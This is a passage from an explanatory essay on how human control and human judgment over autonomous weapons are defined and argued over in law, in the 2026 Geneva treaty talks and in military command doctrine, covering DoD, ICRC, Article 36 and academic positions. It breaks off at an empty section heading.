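# Human Control and Appropriate Human Judgment in Military AI and Autonomy

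## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the two phrases

Armed forces already use weapons that find and strike targets with little or no help from a person. Nearly every government that discusses such weapons says that people must stay in charge of the force they apply, but governments disagree about what that means. Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine sent small quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, shows the difficulty. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators picked the final groups of targets by hand on their screens. Each drone could still adjust its path after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. The person who controlled the strike may have been the operator who made the engagement decision (the last decision to release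 force at a particular target), or equally whoever had chosen the airfields, the drones and the hour long before.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, but the definitions in use are similar. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and engaging means applying force. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changed. The definition may still change, because the White House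 has told the Pentagon to review and update the Directive.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons with the same two verbs and also explains how the force is triggered. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes a weapon that a person activates and that then applies force when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object or person will set the weapon off, or exactly where and when. A later ICRC paper (2026) came closer still to the American wording. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence.

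Read literally, both cover weapons that armies and navies have had for decades. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the international talks in Geneva, gives three examples of defensive systems with autonomous functions: the Phalanx close-in gun, the Aegis weapon system and the Patriot air and missile defence system. All three help to target incoming missiles or other projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could. Most navies use close-in weapons like these, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. The ICRC also lists them, along with active protection systems and mines, though the Directive does not apply to mines. Not all the old examples are defensive. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s,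 could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own.

Critics must therefore object to more than autonomy in this sense, unless they also object to guns that protect ships from missiles. The ICRC's account of present practice helps explain why the older systems caused less alarm. Armed forces have generally used them against military objects such as projectiles and radars, mostly where no civilians were present, and almost always under the watch of an operator who could intervene. Mines are the exception, and the consequences led states to restrict or ban them.

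The Department of Defense has a separate class for semi-autonomous weapons, each of which "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The weapon may find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in. A missile that locks on after launch also qualifies, provided that its users follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. The ICRC has no such intermediate class, but it does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that somebody defined beforehand. It also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that helps people decide, and the Directive does not apply to systems that are not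 weapon systems.

The boundary is less firm than the wording suggests. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Directive's examples do not settle whether a swarm that then hunts for single tanks in the area is still attacking the group that a person selected.

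The two American definitions also use different criteria. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it only for targets that an operator has chosen. Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly count as autonomous by some measures of capacity, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. The US Department of Defense takes a cautious approach to weapons with both modes. Apart from some exempt uses, mainly defensive, they need the same senior approval as any other autonomous weapon. Users choose whether such a weapon acts alone on a given day, so an outsider cannot tell from the hardware which mode is in use.

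### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses a simpler vocabulary based on the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and striking. The Congressional Research Service matches three "loop" phrases to the American categories. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only what an operator has selected, so it is semi-autonomous. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt an engagement. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

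The labels are useful but leave out a good deal. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, objects that they sort weapons along a single dimension, and that one weapon can occupy every position on it. His example is C-RAM, a defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which can run with a person in, on or out of the loop depending on the mode its operator selects. Cox also argues that people make the targeting decision even when the machine fires alone, because the software that classifies incoming objects as threats applies the judgment of the engineers who wrote it.

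That last step is too strong, because the engineers judged a kind of object months or years in advance, not this object in this place with these people underneath. The difference may hardly matter for a mortar round in flight, since so little else behaves like one, but it matters a lot for a truck.

The labels also do not describe the quality of human involvement. A person on the loop needs enough time and a means to intervene, and even then may not understand the situation well enough to do so usefully, as the ICRC (2019) warned. A person in the loop may approve whatever appears on the screen. All three labels describe only the last stage of an operation. They do not identify who chose the area, the target list or the rules the operator was following, and much of the disagreement over human control is about those choices.

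### What the law means by an attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places many of its limits on force by regulating "attacks". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. This is broader than the ordinary meaning, since a unit that returns fire is also carrying out an attack.

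Three rules matter most here. *Distinction* requires parties to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. It also protects soldiers who have clearly surrendered or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

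Cox stresses that proportionality depends on the harm expected before an attack, given the information reasonably available at the time, and not on the harm that follows, a point people often get wrong. A strike that kills many civilians may be lawful if nobody could have foreseen their deaths, and a reckless strike may be unlawful even if it kills no one. Legality therefore depends on what someone judged before the weapon was used, and a weapon does not make judgments in that sense.

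The ICRC and the United States agree on this point. The ICRC holds that human commanders and combatants must fulfil these duties and remain accountable for them. It cites the Protocol, which addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States told the Geneva talks that machines are not "intervening moral agents", that the commander must make the legal judgments, and that weapons do not need to be programmed to make them. The law does ban some weapons outright, such as those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but these bans also limit what people may choose to use.

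The two phrases may differ over how far ahead a person can judge. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person switches it on or only when something sets it off. They also disagree about whether a weapon that can strike several times makes one attack or many. The ICRC holds that each engagement of a specific person or object is an attack, and that it begins at activation. It reasons that the law requires a human assessment, and that no human step remains after activation in which to make one. On this view, the user must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under strict constraints, including limits on the type of target.

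*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is more permissive. It argues that using an anti-tank weapon of this kind could be lawful even where there are heavy construction vehicles that it might mistake for armour, if destroying the tanks is militarily critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians is not excessive. The ICRC would call it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against military vehicles where civilian ones could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Both positions hold a person responsible for a decision made before the weapon finds its target, but they differ on how much error that person may knowingly accept.

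### Control and judgment

Control is the power to start a strike, steer it, limit it or call it off. Judgment is the mental act of weighing reasons for and against using force in the circumstances. People usually exercise the two together and so treat the words as synonyms, but a person can have either without the other.

The 2018 American paper gives the standard case of control without judgment. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and yet be "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. A commander who has lost the radio link to a drone in flight could be in the opposite position. On the feed from a second aircraft, the commander might see a bus pull up beside the target and rightly conclude that the strike should not go ahead, but have no way to stop it.

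American officials also concluded that giving up some control can improve judgment. If automation takes over basic tasks, the operator has more time to understand the wider situation. That is plausible, though it depends on what the operator does with the time. Their other example is an Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground and gives control back once the danger has passed. This example shows only that a system can carry out the pilot's wish not to crash, even if the pilot is not exercising judgment at that moment.

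Campaigners would reply to the case of the button that an operator who approves strikes by reflex isn't really in control. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported from Geneva that several states had already added adjectives such as "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to "human control" so that the control would not be illusory. If "meaningful" already includes informed thought, then part of the dispute over the two words is verbal. How much disagreement remains depends on what each side means by its adjective.

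### The Geneva talks and three views of human control

Governments have argued over these words mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so a minority of states can hold up the rest. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the 128 member states from opening treaty negotiations, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to the wording quoted in Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The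 experts have 2027 and 2028 to do this, and states will decide afterwards whether the result will be binding.

The debate includes three views on what must be left to people. The campaign group Article 36 proposed one of them in 2013, that there must be *meaningful human control* over individual attacks. Someone who holds this view would ask, for each Spiderweb drone, whether a person understood that strike and could control it.

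United States policy instead calls for weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise *appropriate levels of human judgment* over the use of force. The level may vary with the weapon and the situation, and no one needs to be controlling a drone when it strikes if the right people thought carefully enough about sending it.

The remaining view comes from the study of how armed forces work. It locates control in the broad functions of command, which are planning, direction, prioritisation, synchronisation (arranging actions so that they support one another) and deconfliction (keeping them from interfering with one another or with protected people and places). Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018) summarises a meeting in Geneva at which the researcher Merel Ekelhof approached human control through NATO's six-phase process for deliberate targeting. The research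 organisation CNA (2018) also argued for a wider framework of human control, drawing on recent American operations, but it wanted the Geneva talks to focus more on outcomes and less on processes such as control. On this view, the people who controlled Spiderweb were above all those who chose the airfields, assigned the drones and set the hour, whether or not they operated the drones themselves.

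## Human control over each attack

The term "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013, in a paper on British policy by Article 36, a group named after the provision of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, summarised the group's requirements. The operator and others planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

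Only the positive action resembles pulling a trigger, and it isn't enough by itself. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light comes on, without knowing the target or the consequences.

Article 36 was open to replacing the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control", and in 2014 it listed "appropriate" and "necessary" among the alternatives. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), the group called the phrase a placeholder, though it thought "meaningful" covered concerns about dignity that "sufficient" would leave out. It was more committed to the word "control", because it saw control as the means by which people bring their judgement into how a technology operates.

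### Why the unit is the attack

The group wanted control over "individual attacks", a phrase that gives the proposal much of its force. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), likewise called for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

The political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave the legal reason for requiring human control over each attack in their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions, and Roff and Moyes infer from this that its drafters expected people to use their judgement on each attack. An attack here is a tactical event, smaller than an operation or a campaign.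 A general who orders a month of air strikes has therefore not yet exercised control over any of the individual attacks.

Limits on time and area are needed because a commander cannot judge an attack without information about the place and period in which force will be used, and that information goes out of date. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli drone, can search an area for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy could move a mobile radar from the empty field the commander had in mind when approving the launch to a spot beside a school. A shorter flight or a smaller search area would make such an unforeseen strike less likely. Article 36 proposed that weapon reviewers check whether a commander could limit time and area enough to evaluate the particular strikes that might result. It also recognized that the limits depend on each other, since a weapon with a broad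 target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile.

Roff and Moyes admit that the boundaries of an attack are unclear. One attack can include several uses of force against several objects, so control over each attack does not mean approval of each shot. The law does not settle how far apart the objects may be or how long the attack may last, and Roff and Moyes feared that armed forces would exploit this. If a weapon can strike every vehicle of a certain type across a province, its users may come to call all of those strikes one attack, and a single judgement would then cover them all. Roff and Moyes proposed that no weapon may move from one attack to the next without a human order. Their fear is reasonable, but the proposed rule depends on the same unclear definition of "attack", so it needs separate limits on distance and duration.

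### Two ways of filling in the phrase

Roff and Moyes offer the broadest account. They argue that people have more control over a technology if it is predictable, reliable and transparent; if its user has accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting; if someone acts in time and intervention remains possible; and if someone is accountable. They place these conditions in three layers. Before a conflict, designers, buyers and trainers build control into the weapon and its instructions. During the conflict, a commander weighs what the weapon will probably do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted harm. Afterwards, courts and commands hold people to account, and because people expect this, it influences how they act earlier.

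On this account, "timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene where people are too slow. This concession is larger than it looks, because an automatic cut-off is a limit that somebody built in advance, and nobody exercises judgement when it operates.

Horowitz and Scharre started instead from the way soldiers already fight. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows the target only through sensors and processors, and a computer then guides the missile. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may be carrying out a decision that commanders, staff and lawyers made beforehand. When a squad storms a building, one could locate the decisive choice in the rules of engagement, in the local commander's order or in each soldier's shot. Horowitz and Scharre found control in every one of these cases and drew three components from them:

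- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

No single person needs to understand the whole attack, provided that each person answers for their own part. Nor does someone have to press a button for each target. At least thirty countries had defensive systems that fire under human supervision, and Horowitz and Scharre counted these as controlled. The obvious weakness of this method is that a definition fitted to present practice will rule out almost none of it. They argue that armed forces would never adopt a definition that outlawed weapons they already use without controversy.

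### Levels of control and a default rule

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposes a much stricter standard in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He bases it on the psychology of fast, automatic reasoning. People reasoning this way suppress doubt, invent causes, favour whatever is suggested to them and ignore missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle can look like a fighter until someone looks around and sees the wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey therefore grades five levels of control by how much room they leave for slow deliberation.

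Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini adopted the levels with small changes but reached a different rule.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal, given full awareness, time to think and a means to abort | Allowed by default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person deliberates | Allowed by default |
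| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Agreed exceptions, such as targets that people chose in planning |
| 4 | A program selects and engages, and a person can veto | Unacceptable | Agreed exceptions, only for defence against objects |
| 5 | A program selects and engages with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Ruled out, unless limits on space and time are so tight that a person in effect chose the targets |

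Level 3 is what many people mean by a human "in the loop". Sharkey rejects it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who worked at level 3 were significantly less accurate. This shows that human approval may fail as a safeguard when the computer is wrong, but not that level 3 produces more bad strikes overall. Sharkey also argues against level 4, citing the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. He blames the short time operators had to veto the attacks.

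Horowitz and Scharre objected to a similar 2014 statement by Sharkey's committee. They wrote that commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after throwing it. They are right about "full" awareness, and Article 36 avoids the problem by using the word "adequate". The demand for time to deliberate is harder to dismiss, though a fighter pilot with seconds to shoot would not meet it either.

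Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that one level of human control could suit every weapon, and instead identified three roles for the person in control. As a *fail-safe actor*, the person stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an *accountability attractor*, the person is in a position where a court could hold them criminally responsible if an attack breaks the law. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person ensures that no machine makes the decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people, including combatants.

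Their default rule requires level 1 or 2 for every weapon unless states have agreed on an exception. The exceptions depend on the mission, the setting and how the weapon works. A supervisor with a veto may be enough for a weapon that only stops incoming shells in a well-ordered setting. Weapons that loiter, swarm or learn need stricter control.

The British Brimstone missile shows where they draw the line. If an operator fires a salvo at a line of tanks he has identified, the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, and the attack is still at level 1. If the missile searches a "kill box" for whatever tanks it can find, the operator has not chosen the targets. An early version that worked only in autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for laser guidance so that a person could pick the target. This example comes from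 one air force in one counterinsurgency, but it suggests that the distinction matters to soldiers too. The default rule has a political weakness, since states that have argued for a decade about whether to negotiate would have to agree on each exception.

### Control through the weapon and its surroundings

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, focused less on the moment of decision and proposed combining three kinds of measure. The first kind limits the weapon's targets, task, effects, and time and area of operation, and includes ways to switch it off. The second controls the environment, either by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it is active. The third concerns human-machine interaction and allows a person to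 supervise the weapon and intervene.

These measures can partly substitute for one another. A user can reasonably assume that an incoming missile will still be a military objective ten minutes later, but a bridge's status depends on who is using it, so a weapon aimed at bridges would need real-time controls on its surroundings. The study found that limits on the weapon alone would rarely be enough, and that the law seems to require supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. Experts at the workshop that informed the study disagreed about whether better technology could one day replace human control, but both sides accepted all three kinds of measure as a minimum for now.

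The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in 2018. Under *tracking*, the whole system, including its people and machines, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Someone who presses a button when a light comes on meets neither condition, though a weapon that fires with nobody watching could in principle meet both. The conditions explain well why pressing a button is not control, but they are hard to use as a test because an inspector would have to know which reasons are relevant and how the weapon would behave in situations that have not arisen.

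### What the critics of the phrase are criticising

None of these accounts equates control with the engagement decision, though critics have often written as if they did. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, imagines a Reaper drone that strikes a vehicle while its operator is still deliberating, and kills six noncombatants. She complains that public debate would focus only on the operator's control and ignore the developers and the campaign planner who sent the drone there. Merel Ekelhof's study of the targeting process leads to a similar complaint.

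The complaint may be fair to public debate but is less fair to the proposals. Article 36's information requirement covered planners from the start, as Trabucco partly grants, and Roff and Moyes treated design and training as a separate layer. The main disagreement is over whether control at an earlier stage can replace control over the attack itself. Trabucco thinks the earlier control may sometimes be the control that matters, while Roff and Moyes hold that orders from the operational or strategic level can never make up for missing control over the attack. Roff and Moyes can draw on three main arguments, from law, accountability and dignity.

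### The legal argument

The United States and the ICRC agree that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on people, and the legal argument starts from there. Its next premise is that these duties require evaluation as well as measurement. No formula fixes how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, and an object is a lawful target only if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. People can evaluate only the circumstances they know about, and a weapon that selects its target hours later and miles away may strike in circumstances that nobody has evaluated. On this argument, the law therefore implies that someone must control each attack closely enough for the evaluation to still hold when the weapon strikes.

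Trabucco replies that the law of armed conflict does not mention human control. It requires weapons and attacks to comply with its rules, and a weapon that passes a legal review meets that requirement. Horowitz and Scharre similarly asked what problem an extra requirement of human control would solve if someone could use an autonomous weapon in full compliance with the law.

Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a weapon could outperform soldiers on average and still make disastrous errors that any soldier would have avoided. Their examples are image-recognition programs that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Those errors came from tests designed to fool older software, so they are weak evidence of a weapon's error rate today. Roff and Moyes's point that the word "attack" is elastic is a better answer, because it holds however good the machine becomes. If one attack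 can last a week, a commander can comply with the law after judging almost nothing. This supports limits on time, area and type of target more than it supports last-moment approval, which improves on the earlier evaluation only if the person approving has learned something new.

### The accountability argument

Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that someone must be punishable for an unlawful killing, and that a machine cannot be, since it neither suffers nor forms criminal intent. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, and it holds commanders liable for others' crimes only if they could have prevented or punished them. A commander who lacked control over a weapon could truthfully deny having had the intent, the knowledge, or the ability to prevent or punish the crime. Programmers and manufacturers could each say they played only a small part. Without meaningful control, there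 might therefore be no one to hold criminally responsible for a massacre. Compensation from the state would not solve this problem, because paying for damage is different from condemning a crime.

The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks the gap closes if we look at the decision to deploy. In her view, a conscientious commander uses such a weapon only where it can identify when lethal force is permissible, and a commander who uses it elsewhere is to blame for what happens. Johannes Himmelreich offers a matching definition of control, under which commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not come about in those situations without the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the definition but doubt that it helps much, because in a cluttered battle among soldiers, civilians and other machines, commanders may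 be unable to tell whether their situation is relevantly similar to the one they planned for.

That answer limits where a commander may use the weapon, but it does not show that somebody must approve each attack. Lawmakers could also close the gap by changing the rules on liability. Roff and Moyes mention recklessness, strict liability and dereliction of duty as possible models. Human Rights Watch and IHRC would make it a crime to use a weapon without meaningful control, even if nobody was harmed. The Patriot case is a problem for both sides because the system had human supervisors, yet Horowitz and Scharre cite the case as a real example of an error for which possibly nobody would be responsible.

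### The dignity argument

According to the argument from dignity, even an enemy soldier is a person, and killing a person with the respect this demands requires someone to decide to kill that person. Nobody makes that decision about the individual who matches an autonomous weapon's target profile, so, on this view, the weapon's users treat a human being as an object. This objection applies however well the weapon performs. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, told the Geneva talks that people become "zeros and ones" in the weapon's sights. Boulanin and colleagues add that a soldier may show mercy where the law does not require it, while a weapon that fires on every match cannot spare anyone unless a supervisor has time to intervene.

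The complaint is about the people who send the machine, so it is not answered by Burri's objection that a machine cannot be disrespectful, any more than a lion is inconsiderate when it hunts. Ordinary weapons pose a harder problem for the complaint. A gunner who shells a wood because enemy troops are in it makes no decision about any individual there, and few people think that this alone makes the shelling wrong. Boulanin and colleagues reply that the user of a non-autonomous weapon at least chooses the specific target, the time and the place. The gunner does know and choose more, but the men in the wood are still anonymous to him.

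Soldiers can show mercy, but they can also act out of fear, anger and frustration. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines without these emotions might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he warned of daunting technical problems. Civilians whom such a machine spared would have reason to prefer it, even if it lacked respect for them.

Taken strictly, the argument would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons except those aimed at uninhabited military objects such as missiles, rockets and drones. It is most persuasive against weapons that find and attack people who match a profile.

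### The cost of approval

Armed forces want autonomy because machines can be faster and sometimes more accurate than people. Trabucco argues that requiring an operator to authorise every engagement preserves control but removes that advantage.

One reply is that most proponents don't ask for this. Article 36 wanted a person to take a positive action to start an attack, and an attack may include many engagements. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a supervised system shoot down incoming shells without approval, and under level 1 machines may still navigate, track targets and home in on them. For attacks that do need human approval, proponents regard some loss of speed as a benefit, because opposing machines are less likely to set off an unintended war if attacks can go no faster than people can think.

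Requiring human approval still has military disadvantages. An operator cannot approve a new target for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, and a force that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. Supervision is also difficult. Trabucco notes that people struggle to keep pace with a swarm and to stay alert through long hours of waiting. She adds that an operator might react differently to a 95 percent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 percent chance that it is not.

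### What the ICRC and Human Rights Watch ask for in 2026

Human Rights Watch called for a treaty in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published days before the November conference in Geneva, and warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign against autonomous weapons, had said in August that it would accept nothing less than negotiations on a legally binding instrument.

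The ICRC also uses the campaigners' phrase. In the headline of its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it urges states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. But it has never insisted on the wording. In 2024 it said the principle should guide a treaty even if the text did not list human control as a requirement. The ICRC (2026) also says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

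In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to keep the draft text's requirement of human judgement and control, along with the detailed measures for carrying it out. It also asked them to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Finally, it asked them to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. An object that is military only because of its current use, such as a bus carrying troops, may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon finds it.

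The ICRC also wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it asks for limits on duration, area and scale, use only where civilians are absent, and supervision by people who can intervene and switch the weapon off. It does not ask for a person to approve each shot at a warship or missile.

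## What military doctrine means by control

Article 36 and the ICRC ask how far people control what a weapon does in an attack. In military doctrine, the guidance that armed forces write for their commanders and staffs, control is mainly a relationship between people. A commander controls subordinate units, and those units use weapons.

### Command, control, and the two together

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) defines command as the authority of a member of the armed forces over "the direction, coordination, and control of military forces". Control is a commander's narrower authority "over part of the activities of subordinate organizations", or of others the commander does not normally command, and it includes responsibility for implementing orders. "Command and control" adds the activities by which commanders direct and coordinate their forces. NATO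 calls command an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that carries personal responsibility, while a staff often exercises control within the commander's guidelines.

The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) gives the American joint definition of command and control, in which a "properly designated commander" exercises authority over forces and directs them to accomplish a mission. The Air Force uses "control" strictly to mean authority over forces, not the activity of directing them, so an officer aboard a radar aircraft who tells fighters where to fly is doing "battle management".

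The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) defines control as the "regulation of forces and warfighting functions" to accomplish the mission as the commander intends, which is closer to the everyday idea of steering. Control in this sense depends on feedback, because the commander keeps comparing the actual situation with the desired one and decides whether the plan needs adjusting.

None of these definitions refers to the engagement decision. The Air Force also treats control as something one commander delegates to another, so a weapon cannot receive it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, describes delegation more loosely. According to the paper, weapons have for decades held a "proxy" from US troops for the last steps of an attack, selecting a target and striking it. In the Air Force's terms, such a weapon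 has no authority and carries out the order of someone who does.

The list of planning, direction, prioritisation, synchronisation and deconfliction combines terms from several manuals. The US Air Force divides command and control into planning, preparing, executing and assessing, and under preparing it describes coordination that "integrates, synchronizes, and deconflicts operations". NATO has a staff function whose task is to "integrate, coordinate, synchronize and prioritize" actions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Campaign Execution*, which NATO's manual absorbed in 2019, used the same four terms. Direction comes from the definitions. The list omits assessment, which is a real gap because commanders cannot correct their strikes without learning what earlier ones did.

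### The five functions

Each function operates further ahead of a strike in some operations than in others. A headquarters runs on a "battle rhythm", a timetable of meetings and decisions that may be fast or slow. The order of the phases varies less. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) puts four phases before any aircraft attacks: developing the strategy and plan, developing targets, matching weapons and aircraft to them, and writing the tasking order. Execution and assessment follow.

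*Planning* settles what the operation is for and broadly how the force will achieve it. A staff works out the options, the commander decides, and the result is an operation plan. Staffs may write one long before it is needed, and it becomes an operation order when the commander puts it into effect. NATO warns that planners may misjudge the "centre of gravity", the main source of the enemy's strength, in which case a force can carry out every later step well and still fail. They may also misjudge how strong the enemy is. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, give the example of Goose Green in the Falklands War of 1982. The British plan underestimated the Argentine defenders, and the attackers won with heavy losses, including their battalion commander. To catch such errors, NATO suggests appointing a "red team" to attack the plan's logic, or an outsider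 whose job is to dissent.

*Direction* turns the commander's decision into an operation order and control measures such as boundaries and routes. Each commander down the chain then issues more detailed instructions. Direction begins before the operation and continues through it as the situation changes. American doctrine favours orders that explain what to do and why, and leave the method to the subordinate. Subordinates repeat the mission back in a confirmation briefing and later explain in detail how they will carry it out, so the commander can correct misunderstandings before the operation begins.

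Direction can fail when it is too tight. In the US Army's account of May 1940, French doctrine kept decisions with senior commanders, an approach that depended on excellent communications and an equally deliberate enemy. The German advance repeatedly required quick decisions at lower levels.

*Prioritisation* decides which targets get scarce weapons and aircraft first, and which units get support. NATO describes joint targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching suitable capabilities to them in line with the commander's objectives. The commander sets the priorities, and the staff ranks the candidates to produce a prioritised target list, which it needs before it can sensibly share out aircraft. When commanders of equal rank compete for the same support, a common superior settles the dispute, often by ranking their claims. If prioritisation fails, a force can destroy every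 target on its list and still have put its effort into things that matter little. The Air Force therefore has its staffs ask both "Are we doing things right" and "Are we doing the right things".

The air component commander and an operations centre *synchronise* aircraft through the air tasking order, which assigns missions to units. They write it in the last phase before execution and can still adjust it, for instance if the weather changes. A strike that depends on refuelling fails if the tanker is in the wrong place, even if the target is well chosen.

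The German army had this kind of trouble on the ground in 1940. Moving large forces through the Ardennes required complex march tables, but some subordinate commanders found their assigned routes too restrictive and did not enforce march discipline. By the second morning, their independent decisions had caused so many problems that General von Kleist threatened offenders with the death penalty if things got worse.

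For *deconfliction*, commanders manage the space assigned to them, using boundaries between units and an airspace control plan. They may revise both until shortly before a mission, or during it, though NATO cautions that frequent boundary changes cause confusion and can lead troops to fire on their own side. Deconfliction also produces a no-strike list, which can be ready before anyone nominates a target. Under NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of its targeting doctrine, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, decides what goes on the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) likewise separates the no-strike list from the target lists, and it covers a common source of conflict between components, when one attacks an urgent target inside another's area.

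Madison and colleagues describe two failures of this kind. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without briefing one another face to face, and an American A-10 attack aircraft struck a Marine unit by mistake. At Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2015, US forces mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital for a Taliban target and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues blame poor intelligence and communication, but they also say that the attackers failed to positively identify the target before striking. A correct identification at that point could have saved the hospital, so Kunduz does not support the view that only the early stages matter.

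### Positive, negative and procedural control

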